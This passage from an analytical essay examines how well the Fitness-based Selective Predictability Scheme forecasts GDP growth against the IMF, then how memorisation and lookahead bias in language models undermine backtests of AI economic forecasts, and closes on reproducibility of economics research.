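Here $\sigma_P$ is the standard deviation of the country's past growth and $\sigma_S$ is the uncertainty of the SPS forecast. Suppose the SPS forecasts 3 percent growth for a country that has just grown by 6 percent a year. If the country's past growth and the analogues' growth rates both have a standard deviation of 3 points, the 3 and 6 percent figures get equal weight and the combined forecast is 4.5 percent.

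But the random-drawing version measures $\sigma_S$ as the spread of averages over 100 cases, which is ten times smaller. With $\sigma_S = 0.3$, the SPS gets 91 percent of the weight and the forecast is 3.3 percent. Angelini and colleagues define $\sigma_S$ this way but say they made all their forecasts with kernel regression, which gives the larger $\sigma_S$ unless they rescale it. A reader can't tell from the paper which value they used.

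### A near tie in 2017

The first full comparison with the IMF came in a World Bank working paper, Cristelli, Tacchella and colleagues (2017), in *On the predictability of growth*. Pietronero and colleagues reproduced its results for five-year growth. The errors are in percentage points, with intervals of three standard errors on either side:

| Method | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| SPS | 2.01 (1.91–2.11) | 2.64 (2.49–2.80) |
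| SPS with recent growth | 1.97 (1.87–2.07) | 2.60 (2.45–2.75) |
| IMF | 2.03 (1.85–2.22) | 3.05 (2.64–3.48) |

Pietronero and colleagues called the method's accuracy "comparable, and slightly better", which is fair given the near tie on MAE.

The intervals suggest that the comparison may not have been controlled. The standard deviation of the absolute errors, calculated from the MAE and RMSE, is 1.71 points for the SPS and 2.28 for the IMF. If the errors were independent, the SPS interval of ±0.10 would require about 2,600 forecasts and the IMF interval of ±0.185 about 1,400. Either the researchers calculated the two intervals differently, or they scored the SPS on almost twice as many cases as the IMF. If they scored the SPS on more cases, the IMF's cases may have been harder, which could explain some of the difference in RMSE. Both intervals are also much too narrow, because five-year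 windows overlap and countries share global shocks.

The method did worse in the chaotic region, as its designers expected:

| Method | MAE, laminar region | MAE, chaotic region |
|---|---|---|
| SPS | 1.81 | 2.26 |
| SPS with recent growth | 1.94 | 2.08 |

Adding recent growth reduced the error in the chaotic region and increased it in the laminar one. A researcher who saw this table might use the plain SPS for laminar countries and the mixed version for the rest. That would lower the overall MAE to about 1.93, 5 percent below the IMF's, but only because the researcher had chosen the rule by its score on the test years.

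The IMF's forecasts were also more accurate in the laminar region. Pietronero and colleagues took this as a sign that predictability is a general property of countries in that region, which seems right. A finance ministry could use the regions to judge how far to trust a forecast, including the IMF's.

### "25 percent more accurate" in 2018

A year later, the reported advantage was much larger. Tacchella, Mazzilli and Pietronero (2018), in *A dynamical systems approach to gross domestic product forecasting*, described a two-variable model whose errors were mostly predictable in size and unrelated to the IMF's. Sapienza University of Rome, where Pietronero worked, said the model's forecasts were on average 25 percent more accurate than the IMF's. Later papers differ on the figure. Ye and colleagues give it as "more than 25%", while Angelini and colleagues, who include two of the three 2018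 researchers, write "up to 25%".

One change from the earlier work was to smooth the export data. A country's revealed comparative advantage (RCA) in a product often wavers around 1, so the entry in the export table switches between 0 and 1 from year to year. Tacchella and colleagues introduced a statistical model that estimates which of four stages of development each country is most likely to be in for each product each year. Angelini and Di Matteo say that this smoothing can significantly increase the accuracy of the GDP forecasts.

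The developers also had plenty of time to learn from the test years. Tacchella told Lucy, in *Physicists barge in on economists. Predictions ensue*, that the group had been working on the problem for around six years. The trade data behind the method begin in the mid-1990s, so every possible test year had already happened while the group was still refining it. The 25 percent margin is therefore weaker evidence than the same margin on forecasts published in advance, even if nobody tuned the method to the results.

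An advantage over the IMF can also grow because the IMF's measured error goes up. The patent study gives a clear example.

### The patent study and the IMF's missing point

Ye and colleagues asked whether patent data could replace export data. They used 1.4 million patents from the European Patent Office and linked two countries when one's patents cited the other's unusually often. They gave each country an H-index, a measure invented to rank scientists. A country's H-index is at least 10 if 10 of the countries citing it are each cited by 10 or more countries.

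They ran the grid version of the SPS twice, once with the H-index and once with Fitness, for the windows 2008–2013, 2009–2014 and 2010–2015. For each window they used only the ten years of data before the forecast origin. They compared the methods on the same 223 forecasts, which is good practice. The total is puzzling, though, because the sample is limited to countries with all three windows and 223 isn't divisible by three. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how much the errors varied in size.

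| Method | MAE | RMSE | Standard deviation of absolute errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPS with patent H-index | 2.04 | 2.76 | 1.86 |
| SPS with Fitness | 2.17 | 2.80 | 1.77 |
| IMF | 3.22 | 3.75 | 1.92 |

The patent version's MAE was 37 percent below the IMF's, and the Fitness version's was 33 percent below. But the Fitness method was slightly less accurate here than in 2017, when its MAE was 2.01. Its advantage came entirely from the rise in the IMF's MAE from 2.03 to 3.22.

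Some of the rise may be real, since the IMF may have made its 2008–2013 forecast before the worst of the financial crisis, whereas the SPS started from full-year 2008 figures. But the last column suggests another explanation. The IMF's misses varied in size about as much as the other methods' but were a full point larger on average. Adding a constant to every forecast would produce that pattern.

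Inflation could be the constant. Ye and colleagues measured actual growth in constant 2017 dollars, but they don't say whether the IMF figures were also in constant prices, or which edition of the World Economic Outlook (WEO) they came from. The WEO also publishes GDP per capita in current international dollars, which rises with US inflation. The IMF forecasts in the paper's appendix look too high for real growth per person. For Sweden they are 4.1 to 4.4 percent a year, which would be unusually fast for a rich country, while actual growth was about 1.5 percent.

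If the forecasts did include inflation of $c$ points a year, removing it would change the RMSE according to the average overprediction $\mu$:

$$\text{RMSE}_{\text{new}}^2 = \text{RMSE}^2 - 2c\mu + c^2$$

With $c = 2$, the IMF's RMSE would fall below the Fitness method's 2.80 if the IMF's forecasts were on average more than 2.6 points too high. This is plausible, because normally distributed errors with an MAE of 3.22 and an RMSE of 3.75 would have a mean of about 3.1. A mismatch in prices could therefore explain the Fitness method's entire advantage over the IMF. This is an inference from the published numbers, and anyone with the original spreadsheet could check it in minutes.

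The comparison between patents and Fitness has a different weakness, which is that the patent measure was chosen using data from years that overlap with the test windows. Ye and colleagues chose the H-index from five network measures because it had the highest correlation with GDP per capita among European countries. They also found, again using overlapping years, that countries' movements from 2005 to 2015 were less dispersed with the H-index than with the other four. The correlation with income level is only loosely related to five-year growth, so the resulting bias is probably small. But the patent version's lead over Fitness was also small, at 0.13 points in MAE and 0.04 in RMSE, and the three windows share most of their years.

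Ye and colleagues also report that the method predicted the right box on the plane for 66 percent of countries in 2015. But the boxes are large, so a forecast that every country stays in its box would also be right much of the time. If the ten rows run from 1,000 to 100,000 dollars, a country must become up to 58 percent richer to move up one row, and growth of 2 percent a year adds only 10 percent in five years.

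Neither the 2017 table nor the 2022 table includes a naive benchmark. Hellwig found that a single growth rate for all countries did as well as the IMF at this horizon, so it might have done as well as the SPS too. The SPS resembles such a benchmark in that its forecasts are cautious. Among the 20 countries where the patent version most improved on the IMF, its forecasts for 2010–2015 were between 1.2 and 3.5 percent, while the IMF's were between 3.8 and 7.1 percent.

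### Are the errors really unrelated to the IMF's?

Tacchella and colleagues concluded from the uncorrelated errors that their method extracts information that complements standard approaches. Angelini and colleagues report that combining the two sets of forecasts improved accuracy. If the errors were truly uncorrelated, combining the patent study's forecasts, which had RMSEs of 2.80 for Fitness and 3.75 for the IMF, could reduce the RMSE to 2.24, a fifth lower than Fitness alone.

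However, some events surprise everyone, which makes uncorrelated errors unlikely. In 2010 nobody could see the Syrian war, which would send over a million refugees into Lebanon, or the war that began in Ukraine in 2014. The patent study's appendix shows the result for 2010–2015:

| Country | Actual growth | IMF forecast | Patent SPS forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lebanon | −3.5 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| Ukraine | −0.9 | 6.6 | 2.9 |

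Both methods were far too high in both countries, and no method that uses only past data could have avoided most of the miss.

The appendix lists forecasts for 20 countries. Over the 2009–2014 and 2010–2015 windows, the correlation between the two methods' errors is 0.79. This greatly overstates the correlation for all countries, because the list contains the countries where the patent method beat the IMF by the most. Even if the errors were independent and equally variable, choosing the top 20 of 74 countries this way would produce a correlation of about 0.6. So the list can't give a reliable estimate, though the two countries in the table show that at least some of the error is common to both methods.

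A correlation between forecast errors also doesn't measure the average error. Angelini and colleagues found that their models tended to overestimate growth, and Celasun and colleagues found the same for the IMF's forecasts at longer horizons. Two forecasts can both be too high in every country and still have uncorrelated errors, and averaging them would still give forecasts that are too high.

The simplest way to settle this would be to publish the RMSE of a plain average of the two forecasts on the same cases. If their errors are unrelated, the average should clearly beat both.

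### GDP per capita did best on its own

The most informative test of Fitness came from Angelini and colleagues, a team of several Rome group members and two co-authors in London. They wanted to improve the SPS by adding a third variable, Technological Fitness, which applies the Fitness formula to patents instead of exports. To see what each variable contributed, they tried different sets of variables in the version of the SPS that includes recent growth. Their benchmark assumed that growth would continue at its latest rate. They forecast growth one to nine years ahead and scored each horizon on the five most recent windows, which ended in 2013 through 2017.

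| Horizon | Lowest MAE |
|---|---|
| 1 year | The benchmark was about as good as most SPS versions |
| 2 to 4 years | GDP per capita, Fitness and Technological Fitness |
| 5 to 9 years | GDP per capita alone |

At five years, the horizon used in the comparisons with the IMF, the version without Fitness had the lowest error. The researchers write that at six years or more, GDP per capita is "overwhelmingly more relevant" to the forecast than Fitness.

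Angelini and colleagues resampled the 406 available forecasts to measure the noise, and the typical standard deviation of each version's MAE was larger than the difference between any two versions. Only the benchmark was clearly worse. Resampling forecasts one at a time treats them as independent, so the true noise is probably larger. The test therefore doesn't prove that Fitness makes five-year forecasts worse. But Fitness was supposed to drive the method's success, so including it should have lowered the error, and it did not.

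A forecast from GDP per capita and recent growth alone needs no export data or complexity formula, and it avoids the dispute between Fitness and the Economic Complexity Index (ECI). The SPS's earlier wins over the IMF may have come mainly from averaging many past cases, which keeps its forecasts moderate. The 2024 test can't confirm this, since it didn't include the IMF's forecasts. A researcher could check by rerunning the 2017 comparison without Fitness.

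Angelini and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from their four-year forecasts. The three-variable version did better for rich countries with high Fitness and for China, but not for India. It also improved the forecasts for Bahrain and worsened them for Saudi Arabia, which they attribute to Bahrain's economy depending less on raw materials. They recommend choosing the variables to suit the kind of country.

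These explanations are reasonable, but the researchers found the groups by mapping where each version had done better, and on such a map each version always does better in some regions. Choosing among four versions for each of five groups of countries would give $4^5 = 1{,}024$ possible methods. The recommendation needs a test on later years with the groups fixed in advance.

### Settings and possible leaks

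The Rome group's aim was to avoid arbitrary parameters, and the SPS does have far fewer than most forecasting models. It still has several settings that no theory fixes:

| Setting | Choice | Reported check |
|---|---|---|
| Size of boxes (grid version) | 10 by 10, at least 3 past cases | Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which box size made little difference |
| Bandwidth (weighted version) | 0.3 on every axis | None in the 2024 paper |
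| Random draws | 100 cases, 1,000 times | At most about a 1 percent change in the forecast |
| Export threshold | RCA of 1, with smoothing across years | Tacchella and colleagues found that smoothing improved the forecasts |
| Lowest Fitness allowed | Logarithm of −6 | None in the 2024 paper |
| Recent growth | Mixed in or left out | Lowered the 2017 MAE by 2 percent |

Using one bandwidth for every axis also affects how much weight each variable gets. Fitness varies over a much wider range than GDP per capita when both are in logarithms, so a bandwidth of 0.3 requires a closer match on Fitness, relative to its range, than on GDP per capita. Widening the bandwidth along the Fitness axis would move the forecast towards the version that uses GDP per capita alone. This might lower the error if Fitness adds mostly noise to five-year forecasts.

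The cut-off for low Fitness affects which countries the results apply to. Angelini and colleagues removed the 307 cases (8.3 percent) in which the Fitness calculation failed to converge, and they removed the same cases from every version to keep the comparison fair. Most countries where the calculation fails have very low Fitness, which is also where growth is hardest to predict.

Information from the future could also enter the test in three places, most seriously through the rule for selecting past cases. In both Angelini papers, a backtest may use only cases dated before the forecast origin. Read literally, this lets a five-year forecast from 2010 use a country's growth from 2009 to 2014, which breaks the overlap rule. Ye and colleagues avoid the problem because their last training period for a 2010 origin runs from 2005 to 2010. The Angelini papers may have done the same in their code,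 but this isn't stated in the text.

Smoothing the export data could also leak later information into the forecasts. Such models usually estimate each year's stage from the entire series, including later years. The 2024 paper uses trade data from 1996 to 2018, so unless the researchers repeated the smoothing at every forecast origin, a country's Fitness in 2010 reflects what it exported afterwards. They also filled gaps in Technological Fitness by interpolation, which normally uses the next available value.

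The last two leaks would help only the versions that use Fitness or patents. GDP per capita alone still beat those versions at five years, so if the leaks exist, the result is stronger evidence against Fitness.

### The Rome group's defence, and China

Pietronero and colleagues stress that the method uses far less data than the IMF's, applies the same procedure to every country and lets anyone repeat the calculation. This simplicity makes it attractive even if it is only as accurate as the IMF, and they thought that adding elements of the IMF's approach would probably improve it further. But simplicity is an even stronger argument for the version without Fitness, and for forecasting with a single average growth rate.

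They also argue that Fitness explains cases that purely statistical methods get wrong, and their main example is China. The economists Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers argued in 2014 that growth above 6 percent a year rarely lasts much more than a decade before falling back, often suddenly, towards the world average of about 2 percent. On this view, China's boom could end at any time. Brazil, for example, grew rapidly and then stagnated for about twenty years.

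Pietronero and colleagues replied in 2017 that Brazil was the wrong comparison. China's GDP per capita was similar to Brazil's but its Fitness was much higher, so its nearest counterpart on their plane was Japan at an earlier date. They expected China to have "still some years of fast growth". That forecast can't be scored because it gives no growth rate or end date. Pritchett and Summers also described a risk without predicting a particular year.

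In the 2024 paper's forecasts for China, every version of the SPS predicted less growth than China achieved, and the version with Technological Fitness came closest. The researchers noted that China had nearly exhausted the range of industrial products it could add, which they thought pointed to slower growth in the medium term.

The underprediction occurs because a weighted average of past cases can't exceed the fastest of them and usually falls well below it. Mixing in recent growth raises the forecast only part of the way. The SPS will therefore tend to miss growth that no comparable country has had before, which was the most important growth to predict in China's case.

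## Can a pretrained AI model be tested on past data?

A researcher can repair a leaky backtest of the Selective Predictability Scheme (SPS) by deleting every past case that had not ended by the forecast origin. Researchers can't remove later data this way from a large language model such as ChatGPT, a neural network that a company trains to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. When training stops at the knowledge cutoff date, the model's parameters hold traces of almost everything in the collection. If the cutoff is in 2023, the text includes many reports of how fast Vietnam grew from 2010 to 2015, so a researcher who asks the model to forecast that growth from 2010 may get back a memorised figure. Splitting the data into training, validation and test years doesn't help, because the company has already trained the model on the test years.

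### Why the answers can't separate skill from recall

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, put the difficulty formally. Let $I_t$ be the information available at date $t$ and $I_{\text{all}}$ all the information up to the knowledge cutoff. Training turns information into parameters $\theta$, and a model with parameters $\theta$ gives the answer $\delta_\theta(Q_t)$ to a question $Q_t$ asked as of date $t$. The researcher wants the first of these answers but observes the second:

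$$Y_t^{*} = \delta_{\theta(I_t)}(Q_t), \qquad Y = \delta_{\theta(I_{\text{all}})}(Q_t)$$

Knowing the future makes no difference to some tasks, such as finding the company names in a document, but it can affect others. Suppose the task is to judge whether a 2007 article about house prices is optimistic. A model trained on text up to 2007 might label it optimistic, and one trained on text that covers the 2008 crash might label it negative. The article contains no future information, so checking the input data would not reveal that knowledge of the crash had affected the label.

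Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that no instruction to the model lets a researcher work out $Y_t^{*}$ from $Y$. An accurate forecast may come from skill or from recall, and an inaccurate one may come from a lack of skill or from imitating what forecasters were writing at the time. The strongest version of their result is that the outputs provide no information at all about $Y_t^{*}$. The proof assumes nothing about how the model works, so a researcher who knows something about a model's memory can do a little better. But tests of memory can only show that a model has memorised a figure, not that it hasn't, because a differently worded question might still bring the figure out.

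### How much economic data a model can recall

To measure recall, Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a cutoff of October 2023, for the values of US economic indicators on given dates. They supplied only the name of the indicator and the date, and for GDP and inflation they asked for the earliest published estimate. The table shows the mean absolute error in percentage points:

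| Indicator | January 1990 to September 2023 | October 2023 to February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Inflation | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| 10-year Treasury yield | 0.06 | 0.48 |

The model's errors before the cutoff are far too small for real forecasts. Its figures for monthly job growth were exactly right for the last ten years of that period. The errors after the cutoff cover 17 months, or at most six quarters for GDP. The model correctly said whether growth was above 2.5 percent in 96 percent of quarters before the cutoff and 40 percent afterwards. A score of 40 percent is impossible with six quarters, so the second score probably covers only five.

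Recall also depends on how much people write about a subject. For month-end share prices in the decade before the cutoff, the average error was 3 percent for the largest companies and 15 percent for the smallest. If the same holds for countries, a backtest of growth forecasts would overstate a model's accuracy most for the United States and China and least for Samoa. A researcher might then mistake better recall for greater skill at forecasting large economies.

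Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 and found that it recalled GDP less accurately than GPT-4o. They asked for each quarterly figure back to the 1940s ten times and averaged the answers. The averages were close to the actual figures for inflation and unemployment, but for GDP growth they missed most of the quarter-to-quarter swings and followed only the broad business cycle. They suggest that the model or the wording of the question explains the difference. The measure may matter too, since they asked for growth over a single quarter at an annual rate, which varies much more than growth over a year.

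The model's errors show a second kind of leak. Its GDP figures blended the first published estimate with later revisions, even when it was asked for only one of them. Its figure for one quarter also seemed to draw on data for later quarters. The release dates it gave were often accurate but sometimes a few days out, so on a typical day there was a good chance that it treated at least one major statistic as published before it was. A researcher who wants to simulate a forecaster in 2005 therefore can't rely on the model to identify which data forecasters had seen by then.

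### Telling the model to ignore the future

One possible remedy is to tell the model to use only what people knew at the time. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after December 2010 and asked for US GDP growth in each quarter from 1990 to 2023. They tried putting the instruction in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), in the user's message, and in both.

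| Where the instruction stood | Mean absolute error, 1990–2010 | Mean absolute error, 2011–2023 | Quarters without an answer, 2011–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 0.11 | 0.05 | 1 of 51 |
| User's message only | 0.22 | 0.61 | 32 of 50 |
| Both | 0.27 | 0.59 | 38 of 51 |

When the instruction was only in the system prompt, the model was more accurate in the years it was supposed to know nothing about. Lopez-Lira and colleagues report this result, the most striking of the three, in their introduction. In the other two versions, the model usually gave no answer for the later years, and almost all the answers it did give were too high by about 0.6 points.

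That is roughly the error an honest forecaster would have made in 2010 by expecting growth to return to its earlier average. A model that knew the actual figures but imitated such a forecaster would make the same error, and it is impossible to tell from the outputs which happened. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, a 2025 paper, proposes measuring the bias in each application instead of trying to remove it.

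### Hiding names and dates

Another remedy is to mask the data, so that the model can't connect a question with an outcome. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed names, places, numbers and dates from transcripts of earnings calls, then asked GPT-4o to identify the company and date. It named the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, in 66 percent of calls by large companies overall and in 31 percent of calls by small ones. It identified one furniture maker, along with the quarter and year, from a passage about a delayed order and a change in tax law.

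Masking worked better on short texts. When the model saw one anonymised headline at a time, it named the right company in 7.5 percent of cases among the largest firms. The reported baseline is 1.4 percent for a random guess. But always naming the company with the most headlines would have scored 7.0 percent, so the model had learned very little from the headline.

Economic growth data look hard to mask. An anonymous country with over a billion people and thirty years of growth near 10 percent can only be China, and leaving out the population and growth history would remove most of what a forecaster needs. Masking can even improve predictions in some cases. Lopez-Lira and colleagues cite a study in which a model predicted share prices better from anonymised headlines, apparently because its general knowledge about a company had interfered with its predictions.

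### Backtests that look impressive

Several studies have nevertheless scored language models on past data. *Artificial Intelligence and Inflation Forecasts* (2023) used Google's PaLM to forecast US inflation over 2019–2023. PaLM's squared errors were lower than those of the Survey of Professional Forecasters in most years and at almost all horizons. The abstract correctly calls these forecasts "in-sample".

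Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026), in *ChatMacro*, give an example of leakage in such a test. In October 2025 they asked GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was May 2021 and forecast inflation a year ahead. Inflation had not exceeded 5 percent in the previous ten years, yet 17.5 percent of the model's answers put it at 8.6 percent. Actual inflation in May 2022 was 8.5 percent.

Predicting the stock market from news is a harder case, because the model only classifies text. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT and Deepseek*, had GPT-3.5 sort the *Wall Street Journal*'s front-page headlines from 1996 to 2022 into good, bad and neutral news for the market. A higher share of good news in one month predicted higher returns in the next. From 2006 to 2022, forecasts based on this share had a mean squared error 1.17 percent lower than forecasts based on the historical average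 return. Their RMSE was only 0.6 percent lower, but the researchers calculate that an investor could have profited from the forecasts.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-3.5 had seen text up to September 2021 and give three reasons why this should not matter:

- The meaning of words changes little over time, and GPT-4, with later training data, did slightly worse than GPT-3.5.
- GPT-3.5 beat BERT, a model released in 2018, by a steady margin, with no jump between 2018 and 2021.
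- The forecasts did not get worse after September 2021.

The comparison with BERT is weak evidence, because BERT is much smaller and probably memorised less about every year, so recall would also give the larger model a steady margin over it. The third reason relies on the right kind of data, from after the cutoff, but the roughly 65 weeks to the end of 2022 are far too few. If the weekly effect were as strong as the monthly one, the expected test statistic on 65 weeks would be about 0.9, and reliable detection would take about 13 years of data, so this test can't show that the effect persisted.

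The researchers' best defence may be a result they present for another purpose. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, had training data covering the same years, but its classifications predicted nothing. If recall were enough, DeepSeek should have succeeded too. But the researchers tried several models and word lists and found one family that worked, so some of its advantage may be due to chance.

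### Testing only after the cutoff

A pretrained model can't have memorised an outcome that came after its training cutoff. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that post-cutoff data should be the main test whenever there are enough of them, and that adding a short post-cutoff check to a long backtest proves little. *Large Language Models*, a 2024 paper, also says that researchers can draw conclusions from average error only when they have a guarantee about what the training text contained.

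It is hard to guarantee that a pretrained model has not seen the data it is tested on. OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo with knowledge up to April 2023, but its documentation later gave December 2023. A model with web search may also look up the answers. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let models with web search keep estimating statistics for five days after publication, and the estimates jumped to the published figures. A backtest on years after the training cutoff therefore needs a model without web search.

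The larger problem is time. A model with a cutoff in 2025 offers no completed five-year growth period to test until 2030.

### Models trained only on the past

Researchers can instead train a separate model for each forecast origin, using only text written before it. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) mentions one such effort, DatedGPT, and Lopez-Lira and colleagues cite three others. This allows an ordinary backtest but requires many training runs. Crane and colleagues note that these models are much smaller than commercial ones and lack some of their abilities. A good score for a small model with a 2005 cutoff is therefore little evidence of what the latest ChatGPT would have forecast.

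A date-limited model also needs reliably dated text. A web page first published in 2004 may contain a paragraph that someone added in 2012.

### MACROCAST: training on simulated data

Time-series foundation models have the same weakness. They are neural networks trained on large collections of numerical series, and they forecast new series without further estimation. If the training data include US employment through 2024, a backtest on US employment through 2024 is not out-of-sample.

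Carriero and colleagues designed MACROCAST to avoid this. They trained it in two stages:

1. They simulated about ten million artificial series, with trends, cycles, sudden jumps, spikes and drifts back to an average, and trained the network to forecast the later part of each series from the earlier part. No real data entered this stage, which took 28 hours on one graphics processor.
2. For each month in the test, they took the data vintage published that month and estimated several standard economic models on it. They used these to simulate 1,200 artificial histories of the US economy, made another 900 by reshuffling blocks of the vintage itself, and trained the network further on all 2,100. This took nine minutes a month.

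The second stage is affordable because MACROCAST has one million parameters. Chronos-2, the strongest competing model in the test, has 120 million, and retraining a model of that size for 300 months would be too expensive for most institutions.

Carriero and colleagues say that their design rules out leakage entirely. This is true of the data, apart from the choices they acknowledge about transforming and excluding series. But people working in the 2020s designed the simulations, and included jumps and spikes partly because economic data contain them. A designer in 1999, who had not seen 2008 or 2020, might have simulated less volatile data. The effect is probably small, since the same simulations are used for every series and every month.

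For each of the 123 US series in the test, which ran from August 1999 to December 2024, they divided the model's RMSE by that of the benchmark, a first-order autoregression that uses only the series' latest value. The table gives the median of these ratios:

| Model | 1 month ahead | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACROCAST | 0.971 | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.996 |
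| Factor model | 0.979 | 1.004 | 1.005 | 1.007 |
| Bayesian vector autoregression | 0.991 | 1.017 | 1.013 | 1.029 |

MACROCAST beat the benchmark on 86 percent of series one month ahead and about 75 percent twelve months ahead. The typical gain was 3 percent at one month and half a percent at twelve. Many of these wins are not independent evidence, because the series include ten measures of house building and over a dozen of industrial output, which move together.

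The gains also varied widely between series. For the number of people employed, the error one month ahead was 25 percent lower than the benchmark's, and a year ahead it was 10 percent lower. For industrial production, the closest monthly equivalent to GDP in the data, the error was 1 percent lower one month ahead and no better than the benchmark's a year ahead.

The comparison with Chronos-2 gives some idea of how much leakage matters for this type of model. Chronos-2 may have seen some of the outcomes in training, but its median error at one month was only 2 percent below the benchmark's, whereas recall like GPT-4o's would have removed most of the error. Housing is a possible exception, because Chronos-2's error at twelve months was 24 percent below the benchmark's, against 8 percent for MACROCAST. Nobody can tell from the scores whether the larger improvement comes from leakage or from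 broader training.

Carriero and colleagues left out all forecasts for January to June 2020. Squared errors weight large misses so heavily that these months could have dominated the scores. But they made this choice after the event, and it removed the largest shock in the period from a test in which MACROCAST's lead came mostly from the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09. The autoregression was hard to beat in calm years, and it did better on interest rates when the Federal Reserve raised them in 2022–23. A second set of scores that included the pandemic months would have shown how MACROCAST performs when the benchmark fails completely.

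MACROCAST forecasts up to a year ahead for one country with unusually good archives of old data. Its series do not include GDP. Applying the method to five-year growth in 150 countries would require similar archives for all of them.

### Live tests of inflation and growth forecasts

The cleanest test is to ask for forecasts now and wait for the outcomes. Alam and colleagues did this by asking GPT-4 Turbo every hour from 13 May 2024 to 30 June 2025 for estimates of US inflation in the current month and the next twelve. They compared its estimates for the current month with those from a statistical model that the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland updates daily, then repeated the comparison as a backtest on earlier months.

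| Period | Type of test | RMSE, GPT-4 Turbo | RMSE, Cleveland Fed | Wrong direction, GPT-4 Turbo | Wrong direction, Cleveland Fed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 to April 2023 | Backtest, before the cutoff | 0.47 | 0.31 | 24% | 18% |
| May 2023 to April 2024 | Backtest, after the cutoff | 0.48 | 0.13 | 67% | 8% |
| May 2024 to June 2025 | Live | 0.28 | 0.10 | 54% | 15% |

GPT-4 Turbo's error was 1.5 times the Cleveland Fed's before the cutoff and 2.7 times in the live test. Its own error fell in the live test only because inflation had become less volatile. Its year-ahead forecasts barely changed from month to month, regardless of inflation.

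The model had no internet access, so its information was five to thirteen months old when the live test began, depending on which cutoff date is right. The Cleveland Fed, by contrast, had the latest data. The result therefore reflects both a lack of skill and a lack of recent information. When Alam and colleagues added the top ten search results to the question, the forecasts moved more but did not clearly improve.

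Zhao and colleagues gave web search to four newer models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. Every hour, each model estimated 16 US indicators that agencies were about to publish, for periods from November 2025 to March 2026. The main comparison was with the median forecast from Bloomberg's survey of professional economists.

Their main score measures errors by their importance to the stock market. For each release, they convert the gap between the model's estimate and the Bloomberg median into a predicted move in share prices, using the historical relationship between the two, and compare it with the actual move. With $SS$ for the sum of squared errors in these predictions:

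$$\text{score} = \frac{SS_{\text{Bloomberg}} - SS_{\text{model}}}{SS_{\text{Bloomberg}} + SS_{\text{model}}}$$

The Bloomberg median scores 0 by definition. GPT-5 scored +0.004, a statistical tie with the median, and the other three models scored below zero. The models did better than the economists on production and housing and worse on inflation and consumer spending.

A tie on this scale means less than it seems to. Share prices move for many reasons, so if surprises in the statistics explained a fifth of the movement, even a perfect forecaster would score only 0.11. A model that copied the Bloomberg median would also tie, although Zhao and colleagues found no sign of copying in three checks.

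A test in July and August 2026 compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 working alone with a team in which one copy of the model coordinated a researcher and a checker. The single model scored −0.080 and the team +0.020. Much of the difference came from the team staying closer to the economists' median. Relative to each indicator's usual surprise, the team's estimates differed from that median by 0.26 on average, compared with 0.97 for the single model and 0.62 for the published figures. Hellwig similarly found that the IMF's five-year forecasts improve when shrunk towards the average.

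Zhao and colleagues collected hundreds of thousands of estimates, but five months of 16 indicators provide at most about 80 published figures, and only two quarters of GDP. The gap between the number of estimates and the number of published figures is clearest in a second score, based on simulated hourly bets in a prediction market. Three of the four models earned more on GDP than the Atlanta Fed's forecasts did, though less than the New York Fed's. But in one period GPT-5 placed 1,423 bets on GDP, and a single published number settled all of them.

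Live tests also become outdated quickly. When Alam and colleagues published their results in January 2026, GPT-4 Turbo was more than two years old. Both tests cover only the United States and horizons of up to a year. A live test of five-year growth forecasts would be even more outdated, because the developer would probably have withdrawn the model before anyone could score its answers.

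## What makes a forecast test reproducible?

Nobody can repeat a test on a language model that its developer has withdrawn. The error figures from ordinary tests of growth forecasts are also hard to check if the researchers don't publish all the data, code and important settings.

### Three ways to check a result

Someone who doubts a published forecast test can rerun the original code on the original data and check whether the results match. A more demanding check is to write a new program from the published description and see whether it leads to the same conclusion. They can also apply the method to years or countries the original test did not cover.

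Researchers use different terms for these checks. Boylan, Goodwin and colleagues (2015), in *Reproducibility in Forecasting Research*, call a result reproducible if independent researchers get the same numbers from the same data and methods, and replicable if the same methods lead to the same conclusion on different data.

Rerunning the code, rewriting it and testing it on new data catch different mistakes. Suppose a backtest with a 2010 origin breaks the overlap rule by training on five-year periods that ended as late as 2014. Rerunning the code would give the same misleadingly low error every time. A programmer who rewrote the method and applied the rule correctly would get a larger error and look for the reason. Running the faulty code on later years might not reveal the problem, because the leak would lower the error there too. The leak would disappear only when the code forecast outcomes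 that had not happened yet.

### How often economic results reproduce

Chang and Li (2017), in *Is Economics Research Replicable?*, tried to reproduce 67 macroeconomic papers published between 2008 and 2013 in 13 well-regarded journals. Each paper had a main result involving US GDP. Chang and Li required only the same qualitative conclusion. For example, if a paper found that a dollar of government spending raises GDP by two dollars, any figure above one dollar would count. Even so, they reproduced only 22 papers from the available files, and another 7 with help from the original researchers.

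Of the 38 failures, 21 lacked some of the data or code. Another 9 had files that looked complete but did not run or gave different results, 6 relied on confidential data, and 2 needed software that Chang and Li did not have. In a few cases they waited weeks for a program to finish before learning that it was stuck in an endless loop.

Researchers reproduced 59 percent of the papers from journals that required data and code, compared with 21 percent of the others. The requirement may not explain the whole gap, because authors with tidy files may prefer to submit to the stricter journals.

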